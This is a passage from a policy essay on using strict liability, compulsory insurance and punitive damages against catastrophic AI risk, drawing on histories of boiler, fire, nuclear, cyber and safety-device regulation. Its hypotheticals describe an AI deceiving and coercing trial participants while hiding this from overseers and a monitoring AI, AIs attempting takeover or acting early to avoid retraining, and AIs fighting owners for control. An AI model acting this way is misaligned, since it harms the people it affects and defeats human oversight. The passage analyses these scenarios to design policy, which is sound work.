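Since nobody can collect full damages after such a catastrophe, Weil wants developers to pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. He proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

Courts would apply strict liability by treating the training and deployment of AI systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Weil considers this a modest extension of existing law, but he doesn't expect judges to adopt it unless someone persuades them the danger is real.

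Weil's insurance rule would also require a developer to carry liability insurance, in an amount that grows with the dangerous capabilities of its system. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't deploy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements tend to make people more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are. He also warned that the requirements may shut out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. A proven method would make Weil's rule work better, because insurers would know what to look for.

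The punitive damages are the most unusual part. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and it hides this from its human overseers and from another AI that monitors it. The drug then harms 100 participants, causing each a loss of \$100,000. This is a near miss because the developer couldn't have known in advance that the system's misbehavior would be so limited.

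Suppose the jury decides that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing \$1 trillion. The expected harm is \$2 billion, so each participant receives \$20 million in punitive damages on top of the \$100,000. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one victim's punitive award:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

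Here $N$ is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, judged from what the developer knew or should have known at the time. $C_P$ is the victim's own loss, and $C_T$ is the total harm small enough to compensate that the developer should have expected. $E_P$ measures how closely the victim's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average of this measure across all injuries small enough to compensate.

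The award has to be larger when near misses are rare. In the earlier example, the developer is worth \$100 billion and its system creates \$10 billion of expected catastrophic harm a year. If it has a 20% chance of a near miss each year, a \$50 billion award for each near miss would cost it \$10 billion a year on average, which matches the expected harm. The developer would then adopt the \$3 billion method if it prevents the near misses as well as the catastrophe.

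Weil's formula produces the \$50 billion award only if juries calculate $C_T$ from the probabilities before the near miss. If a near miss would do \$10 million of damage and had a 20% chance of happening, the developer should have expected \$2 million of damage. The actual loss is five times that, so the award is five times $N$. But Weil also suggests estimating $C_T$ simply by working out how much payable harm the system has actually done. This shortcut would reduce the award to \$10 billion and its expected cost to \$2 billion a year, and the developer would again reject the method. The clinical trial has the same problem, since \$2 billion is the right total only if the system was certain to cause a near miss.

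Now suppose the chance of a near miss is 2% a year. The award would have to be \$500 billion to create an expected cost of \$10 billion, but the developer has only \$100 billion to lose. Its expected cost is therefore about \$2 billion, and it rejects the method. A developer of this size would face the full \$10 billion expected cost only if the yearly chance of a near miss were at least 10%, and adopting the method would make financial sense only if the chance were at least about 3%.

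American law would have to change a good deal to allow such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims of AI could seldom prove. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The trial participants would receive 200 times their compensation. If the near miss in the \$50 billion example did \$10 million of harm, the ratio would be 5,000. Weil doubts that courts will make these changes on their own and puts more hope in legislation, which could also set out the rules before the first accident.

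Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that courts should treat more kinds of harm as foreseeable and change how they value lost lives, and that part of the punitive damages should go into an AI safety fund. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and wider punitive damages.

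### Suppressed near misses, uncertain juries and unworried developers

These awards give a developer a reason to prevent near misses, which might be much easier than preventing a catastrophe. Suppose better monitoring costs \$200 million a year and cuts the chance of a near miss from 20% to 1%, but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The correct award would rise to \$1 trillion, but the developer could still lose only \$100 billion, so its expected annual cost would be \$1 billion from near misses plus the \$200 million for monitoring. The proven method costs \$3 billion, so the developer would buy the monitoring instead, and the catastrophic risk would not fall.

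Weil's formula divides a fixed total of punitive damages, $N$, among the victims. If a developer prevents some injuries without making a catastrophe less likely, it still owes the same total, and the other victims receive more. The formula also gives more weight to injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk. If one patient suffers because the AI deceived its overseers and another because it misread a chart, most of the money should go to the first patient, so the developer gains little by fixing chart-reading alone.

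This answer works as long as some near misses still happen and the developer can pay for them. It fails in the monitoring example because the developer can't pay \$1 trillion, however the jury weights the injuries. Weil also accepts that a developer that eliminated every injury it could pay for would owe no punitive damages. He told Filan that he worries about companies fixing the smaller cases without solving the larger problem.

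Near misses might also be rare even if nobody suppresses them. Filan suggested that a very capable AI might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that there could be failed takeover attempts, or systems that cared only about a narrow goal and didn't mind being caught afterwards. An AI might also act too early because it expected its developers to retrain it. He said that he doesn't know how common such cases would be, and that other policies would be necessary if they were unlikely. His scheme doesn't strictly need any near misses, because a developer that expects to pay damages will take precautions beforehand.

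A company can also avoid learning how dangerous its system is. Ramakrishnan argues that any form of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their own test results can help victims prove causation and justify punitive damages. Weil's plan could make this worse, because courts would use a developer's internal estimate of the catastrophic risk to calculate the award. Weil also counts what the developer should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But outsiders may find it hard to say what a test would have shown if nobody ran it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts that this would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs.

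A court would need a numerical estimate of the risk, so Weil would have experts list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system was capable of it and estimate how likely the system would be to do it if it were. Their total would be a minimum, because they might have missed some possibilities. Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose a figure.

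Small differences in that figure can change the developer's decision. In the example with a 20% chance of a near miss, a jury that put the catastrophic risk at 0.02% instead of 0.1% would award \$10 billion instead of \$50 billion. The expected cost would be \$2 billion a year, so the developer would reject the method.

Weil thinks juries only have to be roughly right on average, because developers respond to the awards they expect. This is too optimistic, because a jury's overestimate can't fully offset other juries' underestimates if the award is more than the developer can pay. Suppose nine juries in ten would dismiss the catastrophic risk entirely and the tenth would put it at 1%. Their average estimate is still 0.1%. But the tenth jury would award \$500 billion, of which the developer could pay only \$100 billion. A near miss would then cost the developer \$10 billion on average instead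 of \$50 billion, which is too little to make it adopt the method.

Weil's more persuasive reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is. A regulator has to decide how strict to be before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a particular system failed. Liability also doesn't require officials to know which precautions would work.

A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible may also think a near miss is impossible, and then even an enormous award won't influence it. Weil gave LeCun, who was still at Meta, as an example of someone who wouldn't worry. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, because the developer would owe a premium as soon as it deployed, whatever it believed. But the insurer would need to take the danger seriously and have enough money to cover a very large award. In the case with a 2% chance of a near miss,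 paying the full award would take \$500 billion of cover, and Weil told Filan that current policies tend to stop at around \$10 billion.

### Robin Hanson's "foom liability"

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario where an AI improves itself very quickly, hides its changing goals from its owners and then takes control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk was high and little harm if it was low. He reasoned that such a specific disaster should have many near misses, in which the AI tries to deceive or resist its owners and fails. Like Weil, he would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and extra damages that rise as an accident comes closer to catastrophe.

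He would calculate the damages, $D$, as

$$D = (M+H)\,F^N.$$

$H$ is the harm to the victims, while $M$ and $F$ are numbers that policymakers would choose, with $M$ above 0 and $F$ above 1. $N$ (which has a different meaning from Weil's $N$) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
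- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

With this formula, a jury wouldn't have to estimate the probability of human extinction. But it would have to decide whether each condition applied, and Weil points out that many of them are matters of degree. In his clinical trial example, the AI clearly acted as an agent and deceived people, but lawyers could argue about whether its range of tasks was wide and whether its owner monitored it negligently. The victims lost \$10 million. If $M$ is \$10 million and $F$ is 3, again for illustration, damages would be \$180 million with two conditions, \$1.6 billion with four and about \$131 billion with all eight.

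Weil also objects that the formula gives every condition equal weight and doesn't reliably track the size of the risk. All else equal, an AI that stole a little money to finish a task would incur the same multiplier as one that fought its owners for control. The formula also ignores how likely a near miss was, so it wouldn't raise the award when near misses are rare. But the formula's predictability is valuable, and Weil would welcome a simple formula that approximated his own. A legislature could then write it into law and leave juries with easier questions.

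Hanson's approach appealed to some people who disagreed with him about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers catastrophe very likely, said he could see such a regime "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. A response also titled *Foom Liability* describes a first impression that the plan amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, but concludes that it would be better than any likely pause or ban. It suggests that the most ambitious laboratories should carry insurance against \$10 billion to \$100 billion of damage.

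If a near miss has a 2% chance each year, the upper figure of \$100 billion in insurance would be enough to change the developer's decision. With \$100 billion of its own assets also at stake, its expected cost from near misses would be about \$4 billion a year, including a premium that reflected the risk. The \$3 billion method would then be worth buying, provided the insurer lowered the premium for developers that used it. With \$10 billion of insurance, the expected cost would be only \$2.2 billion, and the developer would still refuse. The larger policy would also have to cover punitive damages, which some American states don't let insurers cover.

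## How insurers set safety standards in the past

Compulsory insurance would make AI developers more careful only if insurers could tell which ones were careful. Insurers have faced this problem with other dangerous technologies. Boiler insurers sent an inspector about four times a year, while cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires.

Insurance can also make people careless, because an owner whose insurer will pay for a fire has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. To counter it, an insurer can inspect the property and charge a careful owner less, make a precaution a condition of the policy, or refuse to insure the owner. It can also pay for research. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the US government's road safety agency did, as Trout notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

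The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue think these tools can do more than cancel out moral hazard. In an article for the Cato Institute, they argue that insurers can regulate safety better than governments. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it makes more money if fewer accidents happen. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require policyholders to take it, lower its price and win customers from its rivals. Car insurers, for example, often gave a 20% discount to owners who installed an anti-theft tracking device.

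### Steam boilers

In the 1850s, American boilers exploded almost once every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Most people called the explosions acts of God, and factory owners expected to lose a boiler and a worker or two now and then. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people.

In 1854 Sir William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester, England, that inspected its members' boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. The first company to offer insurance along with inspections opened in 1859, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. An American version, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, followed in 1866.

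A. D. Risteen, who worked for Hartford, explained its methods in a chapter of Zartman's *Yale Readings in Insurance* (1909). Before the company issued a policy, an inspector crawled through the boiler, measured its plates and rivets and answered up to 75 questions about it. A chief inspector then calculated the highest pressure it could safely carry. If the boiler had a dangerous defect, the owner had to repair it, and the boiler had to pass a second inspection. The company would not insure a doubtful boiler at a higher price; Risteen thought no price was high enough. Once a boiler was insured, an inspector usually came four times a year, and at least one visit included a full examination inside and out. The inspector earned the same whether the boiler passed or failed.

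A typical policy cost \$50 for three years and covered \$5,000 of damage. By Risteen's account, about \$40 went to selling the policy and inspecting the boiler, \$5 was profit and \$5 paid for explosions. If each explosion cost the full \$5,000, this was enough for one explosion a year among 3,000 boilers. That is a very good record, but Hartford insured only boilers that had passed its inspection, and many of those would have been safe without it.

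The country as a whole did much worse. Hartford's records, which Scientific American published in *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881), show 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Between October 1867 and the end of 1908, Risteen counted 10,051 explosions and 10,884 deaths in the United States and nearby parts of Canada and Mexico. That is about 244 explosions a year, far more than in the 1850s, though there were also far more boilers.

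Insurers probably missed many of the worst boilers. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 boiler explosions in 1880, more than any other group. Risteen wrote that a single isolated boiler was not worth insuring for less than \$5,000, because the premium wouldn't pay for the inspector's trips. This made the owner of a small, remote mill a poor customer.

Laws eventually covered these owners. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state passed a boiler law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a model code in 1915, almost half a century after Hartford opened, and states and cities then gave it legal force. Hartford's own standards were already the usual specifications for boilers, according to Munich Re's *The history of HSB*, and many states later let insurers' inspectors carry out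 the checks the law required. Steel and boiler design were also improving, and factories were replacing steam engines with electric motors, so insurers don't deserve all the credit for the later fall in explosions.

### Cotton mills and city fires

Fire insurance is the optimists' best historical evidence. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, and his associates set up a mutual insurer. A mutual insurer is owned by the firms it insures, so members kept the savings if they had fewer fires.

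The early mutuals inspected mills only about once a year, often just before a policy expired. Edward Atkinson, who ran the Boston Manufacturers' Mutual from 1878, described in Zartman how he organised inspections every three months and cancelled the policies of dangerous mills that wouldn't improve. He also sorted mills into ten classes and compared each class's losses with its premiums. Losses were more than 60% of premiums in one class and only 10% in another, so he raised rates and demanded better protection where losses were high.

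Automatic sprinklers already existed, but only a few manufacturers had chosen to install them. In about 1880 Atkinson told his fellow insurers that they must make sprinklers a condition of cover, "cost what it might." Some were sceptical and two firmly opposed him. The mills finished more than half of the installation work within ten years and all of it within twenty, though no law required it.

Lower premiums often repaid the cost of sprinklers in four or five years. In a record of 8,942 fires in buildings with sprinklers, the sprinklers put out 5,791 without help and were practically useless in only 483. Nearly half of the failures happened because somebody had shut off the water or the system was faulty or incomplete. Insurers therefore had to keep checking sprinklers after owners installed them. They would also have to keep checking AI models, because a developer could apply an alignment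 method and later undo its effect with further training.

Atkinson's history also contains some evidence that insurance wasn't essential. The mutuals at first refused to cover the rooms where machines opened and cleaned raw cotton because they thought the danger was too great, so the owners probably bore that risk themselves. The owners protected these rooms more heavily than the rest of the mill, and Atkinson calculated that the rooms lost a smaller share of their value to fire.

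The mutuals stayed out of crowded city districts, where a neighbour's carelessness could ruin even a careful owner. Insurers in those districts relied more on common standards. They funded Underwriters Laboratories, which the electrical engineer William Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894 to test wiring and other products. In 1896 insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote uniform rules for sprinklers, and in 1905 their national board published a model building code.

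Insurers could refuse to cover a badly built house, but only a law could stop the owner from living in it. Ben-Shahar and Logue note in *Outsourcing regulation* that state and local governments set building standards and usually adopt some version of a model code. Insurers wrote many of the rules but depended on governments to impose them on everyone. Better water mains and public fire brigades also reduced fire damage. In London, insurers ran the fire engines until the city took over in 1866.

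### Nuclear power

Insurers could learn from thousands of fires and boiler explosions, but they had no such record for nuclear reactors. The worst reactor accident could also cost more than all insurers together could pay. American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and at first nobody would sell it to them.

Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required reactor owners to buy insurance that would pay the public's claims, whoever had caused the accident. Insurers pooled their money to provide \$60 million of cover, the government promised another \$500 million, and the law capped total liability at \$560 million. Contributions from the other reactor owners have since replaced the government's share. In 2024 a plant had \$500 million of private insurance, and the industry would have contributed up to roughly \$16 billion after an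 accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost about 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly \$190 billion.

Other countries also divide the cost of nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the national government at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). In each system, private insurers cover the first part of the loss and leave the largest losses to others.

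Within those limits, the insurers took safety seriously. The American pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers who inspect the plants, and charges more for those with poor ratings. Trout reports that the ratings agree fairly well with those of the federal regulator and the industry's own safety body. The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

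The nuclear power industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), began in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each reactor and spreads the best practices they find. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a utility whose managers ignored repeated warnings. INPO took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

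Utilities already had a financial reason to watch each other before Three Mile Island. A 1975 change to the law required every reactor owner to help pay for a major accident at any other plant, much as Friedman proposes for AI companies. But owners would pay only after an accident, and Trout notes that they created no effective system of self-regulation until one happened. Friedman's plan might fail in the same way. INPO also worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, so its record doesn't show how well peer review would work alone.

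### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance grew out of a California law passed in 2002 that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers began to sue, and insurers offered to pay the legal bills. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find ways to expand the market. It hoped insurers would use their claims records to learn which security measures worked, and then reward companies that adopted them.

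The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security. Companies hid many attacks, so insurers had little to learn from, and what they did learn soon went out of date because attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

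Insurers also had trouble judging how secure their customers were. An insurer might ask on a questionnaire whether a company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The company could truthfully answer yes even if it had forgotten to protect some old accounts. A technical examination would have found those accounts, but insurers worried that requiring one would send customers to a less demanding rival. Most therefore based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so companies had little financial reason to improve their security.

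Some insurers made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the lawyers insurers supplied to manage an investigation sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims could use the record in court. Many companies also rely on the same operating systems and cloud providers, so one attack could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst attacks.

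Trout views cyber insurance more favourably, noting that it has usually been profitable. In 2017 American insurers paid out only about 32% of their cyber premiums, even though the NotPetya attack that year caused about \$3 billion of insured losses worldwide. But profits show only that insurers charged enough in total, which doesn't mean they made anyone safer. An insurer can make money by knowing what hospitals lose on average without knowing which hospitals are careful.

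Insurers probably helped to spread multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making it common, and many still require it. Insurers were poor at discovering which security measures worked, but they could demand a well-known measure once someone else had developed it, as Atkinson did with sprinklers. A proven alignment method would also be a well-known measure, so insurers might be able to demand it too, although checking a model is likely to be harder than checking how employees log in.

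### Abraham and Schwarcz's critique

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think Ben-Shahar and Logue expect too much of insurers. They accept that insurers try to limit moral hazard, but doubt that these efforts usually make the world safer than it would be without insurance.

Suppose a company without insurance has a 4% chance of an accident each year. After it buys a policy, it becomes less careful and the chance rises to 6%. The insurer's inspections then reduce it to 5%. The inspections make an accident less likely, but the public was safer before the company bought insurance. To do a regulator's job, the insurer would have to bring the risk below 4%.

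Competition may stop insurers from trying to prevent losses. If one insurer pays an engineer to make a factory safer, a rival that paid nothing can then offer the factory a lower premium. This is one reason mutuals and monopolies, such as the American nuclear pool, tend to do more to prevent losses. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that mutuals and other specialised insurers can be effective.

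Some evidence supports Ben-Shahar and Logue. In an American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became another 30% safer once the monitoring started. Insurance also seems to have reduced serious pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks. But Trout found studies in which it did little to reduce frequent minor pollution, or made it worse. He concludes that insurers do most good when a company would otherwise have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but his argument fits judgment-proof developers, who take little care and so leave an insurer more to improve.

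Liability insurance has another weakness. An insurer that covered a mill against fire had to pay if the mill burned, but an insurer that covers lawsuits can save money either by preventing harm or by making it difficult to prove. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves less to dispute in court.

Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing it with its competitors. An insurer that covers the whole industry would therefore want each customer to meet the usual standard, but it might resist a better one, because customers that hadn't adopted it would become easier to sue. It might oppose a new alignment method at first, then insist on it once courts expected developers to use it.

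### How AI compares

The successful cases had several advantages that cyber insurers lacked, and AI insurers would have only some of them.

| Condition | Boilers and mills | Nuclear plants | Cyber security | AI with a proven method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many known accidents | Yes | No | Many stay secret | Only for everyday faults |
| Accidents usually affect one customer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
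| Inspectors can find the danger | Yes | Mostly | Often not | Uncertain |
| Experts know what works | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Customer's own property is at risk | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only a small part of a catastrophe |

*Conditions that helped or hindered insurers. The last column assumes that a proven alignment method exists.*

A long record of accidents helped insurers set standards but wasn't essential. Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to study, so their engineers studied how a reactor might fail. AI insurers could try the same approach, but engineers understand the physics of a reactor much better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network. A test that reliably showed that a developer had applied the proven method to a particular model would mostly solve this problem. Without such a test, insurers would have to go back to relying on questionnaires.

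With AI, insurers would find it harder to avoid failures that affect many customers at once. A boiler explosion in Ohio didn't make boilers in Maine explode, so premiums from thousands of safe boilers could pay for it. But thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could affect them all on the same day. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond as they did in cyber insurance, by capping cover and excluding the largest losses. An insurer that excludes the largest losses has no financial reason to ask whether an alignment method prevents them.

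The mill owners also wanted to save their own mills, whereas most of the damage in an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Boiler insurance is an encouraging precedent because Hartford's policies also covered injured workers and the neighbours' property, up to the policy's limit. The inspection that protected the boiler's owner also protected everyone nearby. An alignment inspection would protect outsiders too only if the faults that worried customers had the same causes as the catastrophic ones.

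Refusing cover works best as a way to raise safety standards when a customer can't operate without insurance. A utility can't legally run an uninsured reactor, but a mill owner could run an uninsured boiler. In 2026, American insurers were mostly refusing to cover AI rather than setting standards for it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. When Hartford refused to insure a bad boiler, it told the owner what to repair. Under a blanket exclusion, a company gets no such instructions and couldn't get cover by using a safer model.

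## Safety devices and bonding rules in other industries

Insurers made sprinklers standard in the New England cotton mills, but the companies that build or operate the equipment are the first to decide whether to adopt most safety devices. Railways had to decide whether to buy air brakes, carmakers whether to fit better seat belts, toolmakers whether to build saws that stop when they touch skin, and shipowners whether to order tankers with double hulls. In each case, engineers had a workable design years before most of the industry used it. General adoption took about 13 to 40 years, and the saw brake is still not in general use.

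### Air brakes and automatic couplers

Brakemen on nineteenth-century American freight trains rode the cars and worked the brakes by hand, and men had to step between moving cars to couple them. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented an air brake that let the driver slow the whole train, but railway officials doubted that it would work. By 1880, 2,211 American locomotives and 7,224 cars had his automatic brake, according to Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*.

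By 1889 about 95% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. No federal law yet required them on either. Part of the difference was technical, because Westinghouse had no brake suitable for long freight trains until about 1887. Ownership also mattered. A railway used mostly its own cars in passenger trains, so it benefited from the brakes it bought. Its freight cars travelled in other companies' trains, and an air brake does nothing unless air can reach it through every car between it and the locomotive. The first company to pay for freight brakes therefore gained little.

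The economic historian Mark Aldrich writes that railways began to install freight brakes and Eli Janney's automatic coupler after 1888, partly because both raised productivity. The new Interstate Commerce Commission then published its first accident statistics. In 1889 coupling killed 1.73 of every thousand trainmen, and another 3.25 died by falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions.

In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act (*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*), which gave railroads until January 1, 1898, to comply. The act covered only equipment used in interstate traffic (Federal Railroad Administration, *Milestones in Railroad Safety*). The Interstate Commerce Commission later extended the deadline to 1900, a delay that *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2022) attributes to the power of industry at the time. By 1900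 the equipment was in wide use.

By 1901 the death rate among trainmen from coupling had fallen 55%, to 0.78 per thousand, and the rate from braking had fallen 38%, to 2.03. But their total death rate fell only 14%, from 8.52 to 7.35, because the rate from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54. An alignment method that fixed one kind of AI failure could have a similarly limited effect on total risk.

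Lawsuits can't have caused much of this adoption. An employer could usually avoid paying by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Aldrich estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps \$200 before 1908. At that rate, the fall in coupling and braking deaths saved a railway about 43 cents per trainman per year, not counting injuries.

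A federal law of 1908 raised the cost of a death to about \$2,000, and 44 states passed workers' compensation laws between 1911 and 1921. Large companies suddenly became interested in safety. The fatality rate in steelmaking fell by about two thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, though changes in technology and the workforce also made industrial work safer. Small companies improved less because they paid essentially the same insurance premium regardless of their accident rate.

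### The three-point seat belt

In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at the Swedish carmaker Volvo, designed a seat belt that holds both the chest and the hips and fastens with one hand. Volvo patented the design but let all other carmakers use it for free. The belt was also cheap compared with a car and protected the buyer's own family, so conditions for voluntary adoption were better than for most safety devices.

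In 1967 Bohlin analysed about 28,000 Swedish car accidents and found strong evidence for the three-point belt. People without belts had died in crashes at speeds as low as 12 miles an hour, while nobody wearing a three-point belt had died in one below 60. American carmakers were still slow to adopt it. Ford had offered lap belts as an optional extra in the mid-1950s, but few customers paid for them, and many in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. From 1968 a federal rule required lap and shoulder belts in the front of new cars, but most American manufacturers supplied two separate belts, which were awkward to use. One-piece belts became standard in front seats only with the 1974 models, after the government tightened the rule.

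In the early 1980s, only about one in seven American drivers wore a seat belt. New York made wearing one compulsory in 1984, nearly every other state followed, and about nine in ten people in front seats now wear one.

Volvo's decision let other carmakers use its seat belt, but it couldn't make customers want the belt or wear it. A developer that published a proven alignment method could find customers just as indifferent. If they could switch the method off, some would, just as people shut off the water to the mills' sprinklers.

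### SawStop

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table. The National Consumers League, an American campaign group, estimates that these blades injure 54,850 Americans a year, cause 4,000 amputations and cost society more than \$4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*.

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, developed a table-saw brake called SawStop in 1999. It runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal, and a spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second and drops below the table. Gass demonstrates this by pushing a hot dog into the blade, which barely nicks it.

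Gass showed the device to several large toolmakers, including Ryobi in 2000, but no major toolmaker had adopted it by October 2011, when the federal appeals judge Torruella (2011) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Osorio v. One World Technologies*. Ryobi argued that the brake would make a portable saw larger, heavier and more expensive. Gass put the extra cost at less than \$150, but the saw in the case had cost only \$179. Builders often cut wet or pressure-treated wood, and Gass accepted that either could set off the brake when nobody had touched the blade. Experts disagreed about whether a small saw could absorb the force of the stop. Gass also wanted a royalty, reportedly 8% of the wholesale price.

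On the consumer group's figures, each injury costs about \$73,000, so for society a \$150 brake would be worth its price if it prevented one injury for every 490 saws. But a toolmaker gets none of that benefit unless buyers pay for it or injured people sue. The buyer isn't always the person in danger. In this case a flooring contractor bought the saw, and one of its workers, Carlos Osorio, severely injured his hand on it in 2005.

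Osorio alleged that the toolmakers also refused because they all understood that if one of them adopted the brake, the others would be easier to sue. Such a fear has a sound legal basis. American courts don't normally let a victim use a company's own later improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective, though a lawyer can use it to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies that. The restriction generally doesn't cover a rival's improvements, so one company's new saw could become evidence against the old saws its competitors had sold. Ramakrishnan hopes that this kind of pressure would spread safety precautions among AI developers, but it also gives companies a reason to agree that none of them will adopt a precaution first.

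There is little public evidence for such an agreement. Torruella recorded Osorio's allegation without deciding whether it was true. SawStop later sued the toolmakers for organising a boycott, and in 2015 another federal appeals court let part of the case continue, but SawStop never proved the claim at a trial. Osorio's jury also heard that Ryobi was developing its own flesh-detecting technology in a joint venture with competitors. The companies may have wanted to share research costs, or to keep any one of them from getting ahead. Price, weight and false alarms are enough to explain why the companies refused a licence, though fear of lawsuits may well have made them more reluctant.

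The jury awarded Osorio \$1.5 million in 2010. It found him 35% responsible for the accident, but this did not reduce the award, because he also won on a warranty claim. The appeals court upheld the verdict. It held that under Massachusetts law, a victim doesn't have to show that anyone was already using the safer design or that its benefits exceeded its costs. Jurors can decide for themselves how much the design's price and weight matter.

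This is roughly how optimists hope a court would treat a proven alignment method, but the verdict didn't make the brake standard. At \$150 each, brakes for 10,000 saws would cost \$1.5 million, the same as the damages. Leaving aside legal fees, a company that expected to lose fewer than one such case for every 10,000 saws it sold would save money by paying the damages instead of fitting the brakes. It might also win, as Ryobi did before an Illinois jury in a similar case, although an appeals court later ordered a new trial.

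Gass had meanwhile started a company, SawStop, to make saws with the brake. In 2016 Bosch, a large German rival, finally adopted the idea and brought out a portable saw with a different safety mechanism. Unlike Volvo, which had given its patent away, SawStop argued that Bosch's saw infringed its patents, and in 2017 it won an order that blocked imports.

People connected with SawStop asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission for a mandatory rule in 2003. The commission began formal rulemaking in 2011 and received about 1,600 public comments (Federal Register, 2023). In the test described in its 2017 proposal, a probe standing in for a finger approaches the blade at one metre per second. The saw could cut the probe no deeper than 3.5 millimetres, which leaves it about 3.5 milliseconds to react. After a further notice in 2023, the commission withdrew the proposal on September 29, 2025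 (Federal Register, 2025). To pursue a rule again, it would have to start with a new proposal.

The commission (CPSC) said withdrawing the rule had prevented a "would-be table saw monopoly" for a foreign patent holder, SawStop, which now belongs to a German group. But some of SawStop's patents had expired, and in February 2024 the company had agreed to share one remaining key patent if the commission adopted the rule, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Two other manufacturers, Altendorf and Felder, already sold saws with different active safety systems, though these were sliding-table machines, not cheap portable saws.

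A regulator that wanted to require one company's alignment method would probably face the same objection. It could instead require a result and let developers choose the method, as the 3.5-millimetre limit did, but nobody has such a simple test for alignment.

### Double-hulled tankers

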